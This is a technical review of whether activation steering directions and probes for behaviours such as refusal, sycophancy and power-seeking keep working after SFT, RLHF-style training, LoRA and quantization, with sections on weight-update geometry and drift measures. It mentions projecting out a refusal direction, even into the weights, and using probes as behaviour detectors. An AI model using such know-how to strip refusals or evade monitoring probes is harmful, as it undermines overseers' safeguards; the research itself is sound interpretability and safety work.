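# Does a behavioural steering basis calibrated before fine-tuning still hold after RLHF and other model updates?

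## What is a behavioural steering basis, and what does calibrating it fix?

A behavioural steering basis is a set of directions in a language model's internal activity, together with the settings an operator needs to use them. The operator adds a direction to the model's internal state while it generates text, which changes its behaviour without retraining. One direction may make the model refuse more requests, and another may make it warmer or terser. The operator can also use the same direction to detect a behaviour. The settings specify the layers at which to apply the directions, how strongly to apply them, and the thresholds for detecting a behaviour.

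All of these settings come from measurements on one version of one model. Developers then train that model further or compress it, which changes its parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). Whether the old settings still work afterwards has to be tested. Most direct tests date from 2025 and 2026, and they use openly available models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters.

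### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models discussed here are transformers, stacks of layers that update a vector of numbers for each token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector as it passes through the layers the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, an entry from a learned lookup table. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

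Steering relies on this additivity. When an operator adds a vector to the stream, later layers process it as they would a vector that an earlier layer added.

The same paper also notes that the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it, along with every weight matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. A direction's coordinates therefore have meaning only relative to the weights around them. In principle, an update could leave every answer unchanged and still make every stored direction useless, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the old directions still hold. Fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such a drastic change, since it starts from the old weights.

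### Finding a direction and using it

Steering assumes that a behaviour corresponds, at least roughly, to a straight line in activation space. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) distinguishes a weak form of this idea (some features are approximately linear) from a strong one (nearly all are). Braun considers the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, but steering only requires the behaviour being steered to be approximately linear.

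The usual way to find the line is to write two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that does not, run the model on both, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour absent})$$

Researchers differ over which token to record. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, record the last token of the user's turn. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use multiple-choice questions and record the token of the chosen answer. They randomise which letter stands for the behaviour so that the vector does not simply encode "A" versus "B". This averaging method is called Contrastive Activation Addition. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes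 related methods. One uses the difference between a single pair of prompts, and another takes the first principal component of many differences, which is the line along which they vary most.

A direction has three uses. Write $d = v/\|v\|$ for the same vector scaled to length one.

- Addition pushes the activation along the direction with a strength $a$: $h' = h + a\,v$. A negative $a$ suppresses the behaviour.
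- Removal deletes whatever the activation already holds along the direction: $h' = h - d\,(d^\top h)$.
- A probe only reads. It computes the score $d^\top h$ and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold $t$.

Addition moves every activation by the same amount. Removal moves each activation in proportion to the size of its component along $d$, and because the operation is linear, engineers can also build it permanently into the weights. Many probes come from a classifier fitted to labelled activations instead of the subtraction method, and the direction that best separates two classes is not always the one that steers best.

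### From one direction to a basis

To control several behaviours, the operator adds several vectors, $h' = h + \sum_k a_k v_k$. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for removing several directions, $(I-P)h$, where $P = V^\top (V V^\top)^{\dagger} V$ is a projection and the rows of $V$ are the directions. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which works even when the directions overlap. When $V$ has only one row, the formula removes a single direction.

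Unlike a single direction, the directions in a basis can interfere with each other. The cosine between two directions measures how far they overlap. Near 1, they point almost the same way. At 0, they are perpendicular, so a push along one doesn't change the reading along the other. Directions from real models are often far from perpendicular. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines between tone directions in Llama-3.2-3B from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic). *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which mostly uses Llama 2 7B Chat, reports a correlation of 0.87 between a direction for seeking power and one for coordinating with other AIs.

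Because of this overlap, steering one trait can unintentionally change another. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), its warmth score fell from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the warmth direction raised it only to 30%. After a change of coordinates that made the two directions perpendicular, the same two steering adjustments gave a warmth score of 42%, with sycophancy at the same level as before. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap from the original warmth score to a real tie between the two traits.

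### What calibration fixes

Calibration lets an operator use a list of vectors on a particular model by determining their direction, layer, strength, threshold and cross-talk.

The direction depends on which prompts are used and how many there are. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that on Llama 2 7B Chat, vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between random draws, while those computed from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 across draws. An old direction and a new one, each computed from twenty examples a side, can therefore differ even if the model has not changed.

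Researchers usually choose the layer by sweeping over candidates. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on held-out data and settled on layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, search only from a quarter to four fifths of the way up the model, because earlier work had found steering most effective there. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) looks for bands of neighbouring layers in which steered answers clearly show one behaviour or the other instead of becoming unclassifiable. Calibration fixes the token position along with the layer, because a vector that works on the last token of a prompt may have a different effect when applied to every token of the answer.

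Strength is harder to calibrate because it has no natural unit. Ogasawara and colleagues stress that the same nominal strength can have very different effects for different vectors. For the power trait, the response curve flattened below about −0.6 and peaked near 0.5, beyond which stronger steering produced less of the behaviour. So for each vector, they find the interval over which the response rises steadily and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. Ghasemi and colleagues tuned the additive method in their comparison by looking for the largest strength that still left the text coherent. They had to repeat the search for every combination of attributes because the coefficients interact.

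Some groups express the steering strength relative to the activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies the push by the length of each token's activation, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) multiplies it by the activations' standard deviation. This choice affects how well a basis holds up after an update. If an update doubles the length of the activations at some layer, a constant push becomes half as large relative to them, while a push that scales with length also doubles.

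The operator sets a probe's threshold $t$ by scoring examples and deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. For a given tolerance, $t$ depends only on where the scores lie on the calibrated model.

The last part of calibration is measuring cross-talk, the effect of each direction on behaviours other than its own. An operator can measure it geometrically, using the cosines between directions, or behaviourally. Siu and colleagues measure it behaviourally, by steering one property and recording the change on all their other tests. Steering Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to answer harmful requests also made the models worse on sycophancy. Any correction for cross-talk, such as subtracting from one direction its component along another, relies on the angles between directions in the model used for calibration.

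*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before any test, a practice worth copying here. An operator then carries these fixed values over to the next model version.

### What updates are, and what they can do to a basis

Post-training covers everything after pre-training, the first long pass over raw text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, token by token. Preference training uses judgements about which whole answers are better. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human preferences, fit a reward model that predicts them, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation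 (DPO) uses the same kind of data without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In the third kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does such training with less compute and memory. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. Quantization usually involves no further training. It stores the weights with fewer bits, and according to *QTALE* (2026), going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model by up to a factor of four. Some methods also round the activations (*any4*, 2025), which affects a steering basis more directly than rounding the weights does.

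Any of these updates could damage a basis in several different ways:

1. It can erase the information. The updated model no longer represents the property linearly at that layer, so no direction there will read it or steer it, old or new.
2. It can rotate the information. The property is still present, along a different line. A frozen direction (one taken from the earlier version and used unchanged) then works partly, while a native direction (one extracted from the updated model itself) works fully.
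3. It can shift all the scores by a common amount. A probe still ranks examples in the right order, but its threshold now sits in the wrong place.
4. It can change the response per unit of strength. The direction is still right, and the later layers react to it more or less than they did.
5. It can move the behaviour to other layers, so that a good direction exists but the operator is pushing in the wrong place.
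6. It can produce the behaviour by another mechanism, one that does not pass through the old direction. Glass and colleagues saw refusals return after SFT in models whose weights still carried almost all of the edit that had removed them.

These can occur together, and they can differ between behaviours in the same model. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the truthfulness direction was highly similar in both. The refusal direction had changed and transferred poorly, so judging the basis as a whole would have hidden this difference.

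A poor result with the frozen direction does not by itself show which of the six has occurred, but testing a native direction narrows the possibilities. If the native direction works at the same layer and strength, the information has rotated. If both directions work only at a higher strength, the response has changed. If the native direction works only at another layer, the behaviour has moved. If it works nowhere, the behaviour has lost its linear form or now depends on something else, and adjusting the old vector will not help.

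### A toy example

Rotation is the case that simple geometry can describe. Suppose that in the updated model exactly one unit direction, $d_{new}$, raises a behaviour, and does so in proportion to the push along it. The operator still uses the frozen unit direction $d_{old}$, which is at an angle $\theta$ to $d_{new}$. A push of strength $a$ splits into a useful part, $a\cos\theta$, and a sideways part, $a\sin\theta$, which goes into whatever else the model represents in that region. To recover the full effect, the operator must raise the strength to $a/\cos\theta$, which increases the sideways part to $a\tan\theta$.

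| Cosine between old and new direction | Effect at the old strength | Strength needed for the full effect | Sideways push at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 3.3 | 3.2 |

At a cosine of 0.9, the lost steering strength is easy to miss and easy to restore by steering harder, though this brings an unwanted sideways push about half the size of the intended one. At 0.3, the unwanted push is more than three times the intended one. The required strength would probably also lie far outside the range in which the response is linear, given that the power trait of Ogasawara and colleagues peaked at half the nominal strength. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 2 7B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore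 far above chance but can still be too weak to steer with.

A mismatch between the old and new directions weakens removal more than addition. If an activation lies along $d_{new}$, projecting out $d_{old}$ removes only $\cos^2\theta$ of the component, which is 81% at a cosine of 0.9 and 9% at 0.3. Standard projection also has no strength setting that could be raised to compensate.

Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular native directions before an update and directions 60 degrees apart after it. A unit push along one now moves the reading along the other by $\cos 60° = 0.5$, up from zero. Checking each direction separately would not reveal this. If each has turned 15 degrees towards the other, its cosine with its old direction is still 0.97, which looks like near-perfect stability. The frozen directions now interfere too, even though they are still perpendicular to each other, because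 a unit push along the first moves the reading along the second behaviour's new direction by 0.26.

The example's weak point is its assumption that only one direction raises the behaviour. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, offers some support for the geometric picture. When one of the plane's two axes was random, steering became noticeably worse in most models, and when both were random, it had little or no effect in five of six. But on one unchanged model, Braun and colleagues extracted vectors for the same behaviours from the same samples under different prompt formats. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. Evidently, several rather different directions can drive one behaviour. A low cosine between an old and a new direction is therefore a reason to test the old one, but it does not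 show that the old one has failed.

### How well steering works before any update

Steering vectors have uneven effects even on the model they came from. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each dataset, they steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that shows the behaviour, and defined "steerability" as the slope of that preference against steering strength. The vectors often worked on average, but their effect varied widely between inputs, and on several datasets it was the opposite of what was intended for almost half the inputs. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data.

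Braun and colleagues found much the same on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. About a third of all samples moved against the intended direction, ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst. They could partly predict which behaviours would steer well. In those behaviours, the difference between paired activations points in a similar direction from one pair to the next, and the two classes separate cleanly along the vector. An operator can record both properties for a given model at calibration and measure them again after an update.

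A frozen direction should be compared with a native direction, extracted from the updated model using the same prompts. Suppose the frozen direction moves 60 of 100 inputs the right way on the updated model, and the native direction moves 65. The update then accounts for 5 of the 40 failures, and the steering method accounts for the other 35. Tan and colleagues make a similar comparison across prompt settings. They divide the steerability of a vector extracted in one setting by that of a vector extracted in the setting where they test it. The same ratio works for model versions, but it becomes meaningless when the native direction barely steers, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), which transfers directions from some models to another, uses a fuller design that compares transferred, native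 and random directions over a range of strengths. The native curve shows what linear steering can achieve on that model, and the random curve shows what any push of the same size would do.

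## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights?

An update affects a steering basis only through the weights, which produce the activations that an operator steers and determine how later layers respond to the push. For one weight matrix, the update is the new weights minus the old ones, $\Delta W = W_{new} - W_{old}$. Researchers usually give its size relative to the old weights,

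$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_{old}\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same ratio works for a whole model if one treats all its weights as a single long list.

### Why a small update can move activations a long way

A 4096 by 4096 orthogonal matrix turns its inputs without changing their length. Each of its columns has length 1, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. Suppose we add a rank-one update, $\Delta W = 0.64\,u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. The update acts only on the part of an input that lies along $v$, and its output always lies along $u$. Its norm is 0.64, or 1% of the matrix's norm.

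For an input that points along $v$, the old output is as long as the input, and the update adds a vector 0.64 times as long. If $u$ is perpendicular to the old output, the output turns by about 33 degrees.

In 4,096 dimensions, a random input's component along $v$ is typically about 1/64 of its length, so the update shifts its output by only about 1%. An update of the same norm spread evenly over all directions, such as 0.01 times another orthogonal matrix, would shift every output by exactly 1%. The relative size of an update therefore describes its effect on a typical random input, but can badly understate its effect on particular inputs.

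Under plain gradient descent, each training example changes a weight matrix by the product of an error signal and the input the matrix received, so the update has the most effect on inputs like those in the training data. Optimisers that rescale each entry separately weaken this effect. Still, a behaviour that the training data exercises can shift far more than the update's size relative to the weights suggests.

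### How far each training stage moves the weights

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures the updates between released checkpoints of Olmo-3, Tülu-3 and Zephyr, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the table below, relative size is the ratio defined above, taken over the whole model. Leverage is how sharply the model's next-token probabilities change for a small step along the update, divided by the same figure for random weight changes of equal size. A leverage of 1 means that the update changes those probabilities no more sharply than a random change does.

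| Training stage | Updates measured | Relative size | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pre-training | 2 | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 2 | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR straight from the base model | 5 | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| RLVR after DPO | 3 | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

SFT moved the weights roughly 100 to 400 times as far as RLVR or DPO did, but the smaller updates had much more effect for their size. In the Olmo-3 Instruct model, the RLVR stage moved the weights 150 times less than the SFT stage. The change in the model's output probabilities, measured as KL divergence, grows with the square of the distance, so at equal leverage the change from RLVR would be 22,500 times smaller than the change from SFT. RLVR's higher leverage reduces that factor to about 190. This estimate is rough because it assumes that random changes matter equally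 at both starting points and that the square law still holds for a 16% update.

How far the weights move depends on the training recipe as well as the stage. When Shiromani ran SFT on Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps, the weights moved by 0.13% at the lowest learning rate and 3.7% at a rate 100 times higher. The matching DPO runs moved them by 0.03% and 3.0%. A short SFT run at a low learning rate can therefore move the weights by an amount within the range of a released RLVR stage. The 15% in the table applies to large-scale post-training.

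### Measuring whether the principal subspace has rotated

Size does not show which directions an update disturbs. For that, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

A weight matrix maps each right singular vector $v_i$ to the corresponding left singular vector $u_i$, multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. The top $k$ right singular vectors span the principal subspace on the matrix's input side, and the top $k$ left singular vectors span the one on its output side.

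Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compare the old and new principal subspaces through their principal angles. They put the old top $k$ left singular vectors in a matrix $U_{old}$ and the new ones in $U_{new}$, then compute the singular values of $U_{old}^\top U_{new}$, which are the cosines of the $k$ angles between the two subspaces. If all the cosines equal 1, the subspaces coincide. A cosine of 0 means the new subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the entire old one. They repeat this for the right singular vectors and separately measure how much the weight matrix's singular values have changed.

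Wedin's theorem, a standard result on perturbed matrices, limits the rotation to roughly the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ divided by the gap $\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$. When that gap is small, the angle can overstate the change. For example, if the tenth singular value is 5.00 and the eleventh is 4.90, an update that lowers the tenth by 0.06 and raises the eleventh by 0.06 swaps their order. The top-ten subspace then loses one direction and gains a perpendicular one, so the largest principal angle is 90 degrees, although the matrix acts almost exactly as before.

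### SFT rotates the principal subspace more than RLVR does

Zhu and colleagues applied these measures to Qwen3-8B-Base trained with SFT and then RLVR, to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model given a long reinforcement learning run, and to two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning to similar maths scores. RLVR rotated the principal subspaces only slightly and left the singular values almost unchanged. SFT rotated the subspaces much further and visibly changed the singular values.

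They start from the fact that RLVR learns from answers the model has just generated. Each step reweights those answers towards higher reward, which keeps the new model close to the old one. They argue that the structure of the pre-trained weights then steers these small steps away from the principal directions and into directions where changes affect the model's behaviour less.

The measured rotation is good evidence about released models, but it is weaker evidence for this explanation. The 14B comparison matched maths scores but not update sizes. If SFT moved the weights a hundred times as far, it would rotate the subspace more even without a bias towards principal directions. Shiromani's leverage figures also fit poorly with the claim about insensitive directions, because released RLVR updates changed the output hundreds of times more than random updates of the same size. The small size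 of RLVR updates does not fully explain this high leverage. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an RLVR run on school maths problems had a leverage of about 256 and an SFT run on chat data had 35, both at a relative size of about 0.13%.

None of this is direct evidence about classic RLHF, which uses a learned reward model. Zhu and colleagues report small rotations for two checkpoints they label RLHF, but these were trained with DPO and a similar method, SimPO, neither of which needs a reward model. Shiromani's table covers DPO and RLVR, but not classic RLHF. Like RLVR, classic RLHF trains on the model's own answers, and it usually also penalises distance from the starting model. It therefore probably changes the weights in much the same way as RLVR, but this is an inference.

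### Few weights change visibly, but in nearly every direction

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared individual weights before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. They count DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning. Only one of their checkpoints was trained with PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, and it is a maths model.

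Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that drops any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. Using a test suited to the format, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Shiromani re-ran the released DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B with 32-bit weights. Once rounded to bfloat16, 48% of the weights matched the starting model's, the same share as in the released version.

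Rounding also complicates a second argument that RLVR avoids the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its top singular directions and marked the weights that were largest in the result. RLVR changed these marked weights less often than chance, and weights near zero more often. But a large weight needs a larger change before the change shows up in bfloat16, so some of the apparent avoidance may come from the storage format. They reply that the training software kept its running totals in 32 bits, so rounding alone cannot explain the pattern. That is a fair point, but the stored weights they compared had still been rounded. The principal angles are better evidence because they don't depend on counting which entries changed.

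For steering, the rank of the updates matters more than the number of changed weights. In four models trained with DPO, KTO (another preference method) or reinforcement learning on maths, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. The changed entries are spread over almost all rows and columns, so an operator can't assume that the update had no effect along a given direction. A high-rank update can still be stronger in some directions than in others.

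Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would itself produce. Supervised training on the model's own filtered answers also gave sparse updates, and penalties for moving away from the starting model made little difference. If they are right, the distance between the training text and the model's own output predicts how sparse an update will be better than whether the method was SFT or RL.

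### LoRA adds new singular directions

LoRA restricts the update to low rank, which changes the weights differently from full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the top ten singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with every singular vector of the original. They call a new vector an "intruder dimension" if its cosine with all the old ones is below a threshold. LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA on code or maths had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. On maths, they disappeared at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them.

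The intruders measurably harmed the model. Shrinking their singular values after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, with little loss on the new task. Models fine-tuned with LoRA on one task after another accumulated more intruders, which matters to anyone who uses the same basis across several updates.

Shuttleworth and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning keeps most of the old spectral structure. This is compatible with the apparently contrary result from Zhu and colleagues, because Shuttleworth and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, while Zhu and colleagues compared SFT with RLVR. The intruder test is also lenient, because even at a threshold of 0.9, a vector can turn by 25 degrees without counting as an intruder. The models differ as well, and recent SFT on long reasoning traces may move the weights further than the 2024 recipes did.

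### Two methods that limit or undo SFT's changes

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\, \| U_k^\top\, \Delta W\, V_k \|_F^2$$

Here $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top $k$ singular vectors of the old matrix, with $k = 768$ by default. The penalty grows when training changes how the old principal inputs map onto the old principal outputs, but it doesn't restrict other changes. To justify protecting this block, they report that in the first attention layer, a block covering 5% of the matrix captured about 20% of the gradient energy, though most of the energy lay outside it.

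They trained three models on maths and averaged six tests of other abilities:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SFT with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |

The penalty prevented about a quarter of the loss on the smaller Qwen model and half on the larger one. Maths scores were 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than with ordinary SFT, and training took 6% more GPU time. After a further round of RLVR, the penalised models were still 1.1 to 1.4 points ahead on the other abilities. Jin and colleagues also found less rotation in most layers, and average activations closer to those of the original model.

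SPACE corrects the weights after training and needs no data. Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compute

$$W_{cal} = W_{old} + \Delta W\,(I - V_k V_k^\top),$$

where $V_k$ holds enough of the old matrix's right singular vectors to cover half of its squared singular values. For inputs within that principal subspace, the corrected matrix gives exactly the old output. For inputs perpendicular to it, the matrix gives the fine-tuned output. After maths SFT on six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, SPACE raised average maths scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points over the uncorrected checkpoint and other abilities by 1.0 to 3.7 points.

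SPACE also improved a model already trained with Jin and colleagues' penalty, by 0.9 points on maths and 2.2 elsewhere. The formulas suggest this is because the penalty still lets training send a principal input to an output outside the old top 768, and SPACE removes that change too.

These gains do not show that SFT does most of its damage in the principal subspace, because other abilities also recovered strongly when Bao and colleagues instead removed the update from the lowest-ranked input directions. Maths gained almost nothing in that comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, maths SFT cut the score on an instruction-following test from 81.9 to 29.1, and SPACE raised it only to 36.8.

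### What this implies for a steering basis

These experiments measured weights, outputs and benchmark scores. None of the results above came from applying a steering vector, so the consequences for a steering basis are inferred, and they depend on where its directions come from.

An operator can build a basis from the weights, for example from the top left singular vectors of a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Going by the measured angles, those vectors should barely move under RLVR or DPO. After large-scale SFT, the operator should recompute them. After low-rank LoRA, the old vectors may survive at different positions because an intruder singular vector now ranks above them. It is therefore safer to match old and new vectors by cosine than by position, though a vector that has not moved can still have a different effect.

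Most steering directions come from activations, and they may not share this stability. A direction for a narrow behaviour may lie outside the principal subspace, among the weaker directions where, if Zhu and colleagues are right, RLVR makes most of its changes. An activation also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so small changes in many matrices can add up.

A steering direction is even more sensitive because it is calculated by subtraction. Suppose activations have length 100, and the average activations with and without the behaviour differ by a vector of length 5. If an update shifts one average by 2 but not the other, the activations have moved by only 2%, yet the direction between the averages can turn by up to 24 degrees. If the update shifts both averages by the same vector, the direction does not turn at all. Neither the size of the weight update nor the rotation of the principal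 subspace shows which of these has happened.

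## How far do a model's internal representations move?

Researchers measure how an update changed a model's activations by running the old and new models on the same inputs. They stack the old model's activations at one layer into a matrix $X$, with one row per input, and the new model's into a matrix $Y$. The difference between $X$ and $Y$ is the representation drift.

Several measures reduce this drift to a single number, but each ignores some kinds of change. For a steering basis, the most important changes are rotations and common shifts, where the same vector is added to every activation. Rotating all the activations together can make a frozen direction unusable. A common shift leaves the direction intact but can make a probe's threshold wrong.

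### Four measures of drift

The simplest measure is the centroid distance, which is the distance between the mean old activation and the mean new one. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* used it to compare tuned models with their starting points. The centroid distance captures a shift shared by all inputs, but it is zero if an update moves the activations for half the inputs one way and those for the other half equally far the opposite way.

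Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange the inputs relative to each other. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) gives the linear version:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

$K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the old activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average old activation from each. $L_{ij}$ is the same quantity for the new activations. A rotation leaves dot products unchanged, subtracting the average removes a common shift, and the division removes a uniform change of scale, so CKA equals 1 after any of these changes.

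CKA has two other weaknesses. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, cites earlier work showing that high-variance directions can dominate the score even when a task depends on low-variance ones. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard score also tends towards 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. A debiased version corrects this, and without it a high CKA from fifty prompts and 4,096 dimensions is little evidence that two sets of representations are similar.

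Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after applying the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises $\|XR - Y\|_F$. Rotating the activations therefore doesn't change it, but shifting them all by the same amount does unless researchers centre them first, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does. Procrustes gives weak patterns more relative weight than CKA does. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), CKA weights each pattern the two versions share by the square of its singular value, while Procrustes uses the singular value itself. A pattern with a tenth of the largest singular value therefore gets a tenth as much weight as the strongest pattern in Procrustes, and a hundredth as much in CKA.

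The name Shesha refers to two quantities. Raju first defined it for a single model, as the rank correlation between two sets of pairwise cosine distances between inputs, each computed from a random half of the coordinates. This score changes under rotation. When Raju rotated one representation into its principal axes, Shesha fell from 0.903 to near zero, while CKA stayed at 1.

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) uses a different formula to compare two model versions. It computes cosine distances within each version, using all the coordinates, and defines drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Rotation doesn't affect this score because it leaves cosines unchanged, but a common shift changes them and so can affect the score.

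| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores a common shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | No | No |
| CKA | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after centring |
| Shesha within one model | No | No |
| Shesha drift between versions | Yes | No |

The most direct way to detect rotation is to take the cosine between the old and new activations for the same token. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) made a similar comparison between the average activations of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, with tokens grouped by properties such as the entropy of the incoming token. When the tuned model processed text it had not written, the cosines with the base model were between 0.33 and 0.74 for all but one property. When it processed its own output, they fell to between −0.06 and −0.38. The tuned model's averages had a similar shape in the two conditions but pointed in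 different directions, a difference that Procrustes and CKA ignore. Since steering usually acts while a model is processing its own output, researchers should measure drift on that text too.

### Drift between base and instruction-tuned models

*The Geometric Canary* compares 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Raju ran 200 short prompts through each pair and averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each prompt. Shesha drift ranged from 10.3% to 41.6% and averaged 25.1%, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.75 between the old and new distances. Drift measured as 1 minus CKA ranged from 3.5% to 31.6% and averaged 12.9%. Procrustes drift ranged from 2.6% to 28.0%.

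| Pair | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-1.1B and BLOOMZ | 10.3% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B deduped | 10.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Instruct | 13.0% | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Instruct | 34.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| BLOOM-560M and BLOOMZ | 35.5% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| SmolLM-360M and Instruct | 41.6% | 24.5% | 17.5% |

Which pairs moved most depends on the measure. Llama-3.2-1B moved more than twice as far as Qwen2-1.5B by Shesha, but less than a fifth as far by Procrustes.

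The Shesha drift score and CKA both ignore rotation, so Raju's conclusion that Shesha is more sensitive because CKA ignores rotation can't explain these results. A likelier explanation is that the two scores use different scales and weight weak patterns differently. Shesha's 25.1% against CKA's 12.9% does not mean that Shesha found twice as much change.

Differences in the prompts may also account for some of the measured drift. Raju applied a chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, wherever a model had one. If only the tuned model in a pair had a template, the two models received different text.

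The second model in the Pythia pair is a separate pre-training run on deduplicated data, not an instruction-tuned version of the first. Yet the pair has the lowest CKA and Procrustes drift of all 23 pairs and the second-lowest Shesha drift. There is little reason to expect a steering direction from one of these models to work in the other, so directions can fail to transfer even when drift scores are low.

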